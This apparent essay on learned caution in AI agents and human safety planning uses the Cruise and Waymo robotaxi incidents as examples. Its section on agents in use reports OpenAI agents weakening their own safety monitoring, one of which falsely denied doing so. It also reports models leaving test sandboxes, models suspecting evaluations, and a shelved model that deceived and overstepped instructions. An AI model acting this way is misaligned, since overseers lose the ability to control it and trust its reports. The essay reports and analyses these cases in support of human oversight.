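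Both documents say that reporting that a task can't be done within the rules is better than finding a way around them. The scoring of ordinary training tasks can discourage such reports. If a model earns 1 for a finished task and 0 for an honest report of failure, it has the same incentive to guess that Search-R1 had. Developers therefore have to reward honest reports as well as describe them in a document.

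### Agents in use and under test

Published incidents show that this problem also occurs outside benchmarks. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. On 20 October, OpenAI described two more recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

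The October cases fit Li and Zhao's description well because the agents had a legitimate task but exceeded the authority that came with it. The total of 19 can't show how common such behaviour is, because it is reported without the number of tasks the agents performed and includes only cases that OpenAI detected and chose to publish.

Before release, Anthropic ran its models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment, and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and the later Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The rate for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model, was 3.3%. The twelvefold drop between Mythos versions suggests that training can change this behaviour substantially.

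It is less certain how much of the improvement carries over to real use. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicions of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that, in a separate test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects a test may act more cautiously than it would in real use.

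A deliberately extreme example shows why this matters. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of scenarios and never leaves the sandbox in those. An overall rate of 3.1% would then mean that it leaves in about 78% of the scenarios it takes to be real (0.031 ÷ 0.04). The 96% and 3.1% figures come from different tests, and a model may suspect a test without changing what it does, so there is no reason to think the true rate is close to 78%. But the overall rate alone can't rule that out. Researchers would need to compare the model's behaviour in scenarios it does and doesn't find suspicious, then check both against records of real use.

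## Why cautious agents do not replace human safety planning

Mohammedalamen and colleagues end *Learning to Be Cautious* by saying that automated safety measures are "meant to complement, not replace, human judgment and safety planning". Mohammedalamen and Bowling repeat this in their paper on hidden rewards and warn other researchers not to rely solely on such methods. The warning follows from how the method works. Before the k-of-N algorithm starts, people make several decisions that determine whether its caution does any good, and the algorithm can't change them.

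### What people supply

| Left to people | In the tests | For a car in snow |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as harm | Penalties for collisions and for leaving the road | Whether blocking an ambulance has a penalty |
| How cautious to be | k and N | How much delay is worth how much risk |
| What help is worth | A fixed reward, such as 0.25 | The time and skill of a remote operator |
| Whether help exists | A signal that is always right | Enough operators on duty |
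| Where the agent operates | A small simulated world | Which roads, in which weather |

Mohammedalamen and colleagues describe their method as needing no task-specific safety information. This is true in that nobody labels the safe states or actions, but the reward is specific to the task and is the agent's only source of information about harm.

Suppose the true value of an action is r(s,a) − h(s,a), where r is the reward the designers wrote and h is a harm they forgot. Every network in the ensemble learns to predict r, and none of them has any data on h. The networks may disagree about r on snow, but their disagreement does not measure h, whatever values of k and N are chosen.

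Pessimism can even worsen a harm that the designers forgot to include in the reward. In the driving test, a stationary car earns 0 whatever is on the road, because it makes no progress and hits nothing. Stopping is therefore the only option that can't score badly, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent will favour it. If the car is in front of a fire station, stopping may be the most harmful thing it could do.

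The degree of caution is a judgement about acceptable risk. Suppose 5% of the networks predict that an action will lose D, the rest predict a gain of G, and doing nothing earns 0. An agent that averages the worst share α of the predictions, with α above 0.05, takes the action only if

$$\frac{(\alpha-0.05)\,G - 0.05\,D}{\alpha} > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{D}{G} < \frac{\alpha-0.05}{0.05}$$

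A risk-neutral agent (α = 1) accepts a possible loss of up to 19 times the gain, compared with 9 times at α = 0.5 and 3 times at α = 0.2. More training data won't show which limit is right, since that depends on who would bear the loss and whether they agreed to it. Mohammedalamen and colleagues leave the choice to the practitioner because some applications need more caution than others.

People must also choose what value to assign to help, as the image tests showed. Whether help is available depends on staffing. In a deployed system, the signal that help is available might show only that the line to the operators is open, even if forty cars are already waiting.

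People also decide where the agent works. A careful driver who sees a blizzard may leave the car at home. The driving agent can slow down or change lanes, but it is already on the road when it makes its first choice.

Finally, someone has to make sure that the training rewards are correct, because all the networks would learn the same mistake from an incorrect one. Mohammedalamen and Bowling assume that every reward the agent observes is truthful and leave noisy or adversarial rewards to future work.

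### Making an agent too cautious

Mohammedalamen and colleagues also warn that an adversary could make an agent excessively conservative by manipulating its uncertainty or concealing features that matter to its reward. They add that their framework is designed to make the agent act cautiously, but that seems more like a reason to expect this problem than a solution to it.

The basic image task shows how easy this might be. Suppose every network predicts 0.98 for calling a picture "7" and nothing for any other digit, while help earns 0.25. An attacker adds a mark that makes some of the networks predict 0 for "7" as well. To make a risk-neutral agent ask for help, the attacker has to change about three-quarters of the networks, because the average must fall below 0.25. The 1-of-20 agent asks for help once

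$$0.98\,(1-q)^{20} < 0.25$$

where q is the share of networks the mark has changed. About 7% is enough. A setting that lets a few worried networks stop the agent also lets an attacker stop it by worrying a few networks.

Simple attacks have already worked on real cars. In July 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel immobilised driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. One stopped taxi is mostly a nuisance, but an attacker who could make many agents ask for help at once would keep operators from reaching the cases that needed them.

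Designers can't remove this weakness just by making the agent less cautious, since a less cautious agent is easier to lead into a real hazard. They have to work out who might want to stop the agent and who might want to use it to hurt someone, and the reward contains no information about either.

### What safety planning involves

Safety engineers have procedures for the decisions that the algorithm leaves open. For a car that may meet snow, the work could go like this:

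1. Analyse the hazards. Engineers list what could go wrong, who could be hurt and how badly. In road vehicles, the standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from faulty electronics and software. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards from a system that works exactly as designed when the design isn't good enough, such as a camera that can't distinguish black ice from a wet road.
2. Set limits of operation. SAE J3016, which defines the industry's terms for driving automation, calls the conditions a system is built for its *operational design domain*. A crude limit for this car would be no driving below 2 °C.
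3. Choose a fallback state. If the car can't continue, it has to end up somewhere. J3016 calls this a *minimal risk condition*, and stopping at the roadside is a common choice.
4. Staff the oversight. Someone has to settle how many operators are on duty, how fast they must answer, what they may order the car to do, and what the car does if nobody answers.
5. Write a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around this document.
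6. Decide whether to deploy. A person with the authority to refuse reads the safety case and answers yes or no.
7. Review incidents, and return to the first step with what they reveal.

Learned caution could help with several of these steps. For example, an agent might choose among fallbacks or reduce the number of calls to operators. Its test results would then become part of the evidence in the safety case. But the agent can't write the list of hazards, because it doesn't take into account any hazard that nobody has scored.

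The European Union's AI Act makes part of this procedure a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 9 requires providers to manage risk throughout a system's life. They must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, remove what they can through better design, control what remains, and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. An agent that slows down when unsure would be one such control, but it could not judge whether the residual risk is acceptable.

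Article 14 requires providers to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to override the system or halt it "in a safe state", and must stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on its output. Overseers can halt the system in a safe state only if the engineers have identified one in the third step.

The Act dates from 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk AI were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Cars mostly fall outside both articles because the Act leaves them to the EU's law on vehicle approval.

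### The fallback that dragged a pedestrian

Two incidents in San Francisco show how hard it is to choose a fallback. Engineers designed the cautious behaviour in both cases. Neither company is known to have trained its cars with the methods described here, so the incidents are evidence about caution in general, not about the k-of-N algorithm.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) used reports that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next. His times, given below, count from the moment the taxi hit her.

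| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane. Braking now would avoid her, but the taxi speeds up slightly. |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph. Its software registers a side impact. |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops, with the woman underneath. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over. |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that it is already moving. |
| 5.8 | The software detects a slipping wheel and begins a gradual stop. |
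| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet. |

Carrier Management (2024), an insurance news site, reported that she survived. If the wheel had not slipped, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet.

The software pulled the car over as a precaution, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Koopman notes that a minimal risk condition doesn't have to minimise risk, despite its name. J3016 defines it only as a stable stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. He also suggests that Cruise may have chosen this design because it was under heavy criticism for earlier, much-publicised incidents in which its stranded cars had blocked traffic.

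Suppose that moving with a person underneath the car is 10,000 times as bad as standing in the lane for another minute. The car should then move only if the chance that someone is there is below 1 in 10,000. This car had just hit something and lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away, so it had no grounds for that much confidence. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote staff after any detected collision, even if the wait disrupts traffic.

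The k-of-N agent would not have solved this problem. It accounts for uncertainty about rewards but treats its reading of the state as correct. Even if all its networks predicted a very low reward for dragging a person, it would still pull over when its sensors indicated a clear road and a side impact.

Cruise's engineering review found no hardware or software fault, so this is the kind of hazard ISO 21448 covers. Cruise, which has since closed down, recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023. It stated that a car with the new version would have stayed where it was, according to the US road-safety regulator's summary of its investigation (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025).

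### When every car asks at once

The opposite happened in the other incident. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left 130,000 customers without electricity at one point, as Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports. Traffic lights went dark across the city, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

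Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and sometimes ask a remote operator to confirm that they have made the safest choice. Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. On that Saturday, the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals. A spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited for answers on streets that were already jammed.

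Some invented numbers show how quickly such a system can seize up. Suppose there are 1,000 cars and a check takes an operator 30 seconds. If each car asks once every five hours, the fleet makes 200 requests an hour, and two operators can just about cope. A careful company might employ ten, who can complete 1,200 checks an hour. Now the lights fail, and each car needs a check after every 15 minutes of driving. Each completed check buys one car a quarter of an hour on the move, so the number of cars moving at any time is at most

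$$1{,}200 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 300$$

The other 700 are standing at junctions. Each waits about 35 minutes for a 30-second check, even though the company has five times the staff it normally needs.

The requests arrive together because the cars run the same software and face the same confusing event. The theorems about mentors limit how many questions an agent asks over a long run, but not how many arrive in the same hour, and they assume that the mentor answers each one immediately.

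Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Tow-truck operators spent hours removing some of them, and others reportedly blocked emergency vehicles. Axios points out that hundreds of frozen cars could lead to deaths after an earthquake or during a fire. According to a commentary published by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS), some of the taxis were also blocking one another. An operator who helps each car separately may then achieve little, because the first car in the queue for help may be unable to move until the tenth does.

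During the power cut, Waymo suspended its service and told the cars to pull over and park. Afterwards it began giving the whole fleet information about regional outages so that the cars could cross dark junctions more decisively, which implies that its engineers thought the cars had been too cautious.

Cruise used a recall to make its cars stay still after a collision, while Waymo had to stop its cars from standing still in a blackout. Both cases support Mohammedalamen and colleagues' claim that the right cautious act varies with the situation, and a car that could learn the difference would be valuable. But neither lesson was in the data the cars had at the time. People had to investigate the incidents, decide that blocking a junction or moving again after a crash counts as harm, and design the cars accordingly.

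### Deciding whether to release a model

Some safety decisions are about the agent as a whole, such as whether to release it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. According to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company regarded as high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

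A cautious agent chooses among the actions available to it, and these do not normally include preventing its own release. Even if they did, the model's assessment of its own safety would be poor evidence, because the tests found that it overstepped its instructions and deceived people. The release decision also required a comparison with other models and a standard for what is good enough, and both have to come from outside the model.

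The same decision involved a trade-off like the choice of k and N. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that ability against unauthorised behaviour. Users want an agent that doesn't give up at the first obstacle. People should decide how much unauthorised behaviour to accept in return.

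OpenAI's published safety material describes other steps from the list above. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend and could block the model from use even inside the company. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its systems. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August, once new safety requirements were in place.

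In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit for scrapping the model but argues that a private company should not be the one to make that decision. The worry is reasonable, because a company that shelves a model loses revenue and may fall behind competitors, and outsiders can't easily tell how many doubtful models it has released. These are reasons to have somebody else check the decision, but they don't suggest that the model could have made it.

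### How well people oversee machines

Closer human oversight would not be enough, because it also has serious weaknesses, as the same incidents show.

People are slow to intervene. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the collision, which is quick for a person, but the taxi had already been moving for some of that time. People are also scarce, as Waymo's backlog showed, and they come to trust a machine that usually works. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver at the wheel had been looking at a phone. Koopman argues that a supervisor in the Cruise taxi could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the collision. That is plausible, but the Uber crash shows that a supervisor may not be paying attention.

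An overseer also often learns what a language-model agent did from the agent's own report, which can be false. In one of the incidents that OpenAI described in October 2026, an agent falsely denied having weakened its monitoring.

Organisations can fail even when individuals notice the problem. Cruise's remote contractors saw the collision and seem to have known almost immediately that the taxi had dragged the woman. Twenty minutes later, the company classed the event as a minor collision. Its crisis team didn't establish that she had been dragged until 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash. Cruise had a written plan for such emergencies, but staff set it aside as "too manually intensive". A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that anyone at the company or its contractors did.

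Hazard analysis depends on people imagining what could happen, so it is incomplete for the same reason as written rules. Some Cruise staff, for example, dismissed the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as an "insane hypothetical". The best argument for including learned caution in a safety plan is that an agent that becomes careful in unfamiliar situations may cope with some hazards its planners left out.

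The objection that people react too slowly applies mainly to those who are supposed to step in at the last moment, and much less to decisions made beforehand. For example, the rule "After a collision, stay still until a person has looked" doesn't require anyone to react quickly, because the car waits. Human planners can take their time over such rules and leave the fraction of a second before an impact to the machine.

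Companies also need to plan for times when there are too few operators to answer every request. A company can estimate how many requests would arrive in a citywide power cut, rehearse it, and decide what the cars should do if the queue grows too long. Better automation also helps by sending people fewer questions, as Waymo's update was meant to do. If the networks in an ensemble disagree much more about one junction than another, operators could deal with that one first, although this ranking would miss any danger that all the networks fail to detect.

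Over-trust is harder to fix. A reviewer who misses half of an agent's bad actions still halves the number that get through, but only if the designers don't relax the agent's own limits because a person is watching. The designers can at least measure how alert reviewers are. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans, and a company could similarly add known bad actions to the requests its reviewers check.

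The agent still lacks the same information when human oversight has these weaknesses. Even if operators answer too slowly, the ensemble can't learn about a harm that nobody scored, and somebody has to choose k. Poor oversight does justify adding a second set of people with different incentives. After the collision, Cruise's chief executive called it an "extremely rare event" and the company kept its fleet running. On 24 October, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits, stating in part, as Cruise acknowledged, that the company had not disclosed the dragging when they met the morning after the collision.
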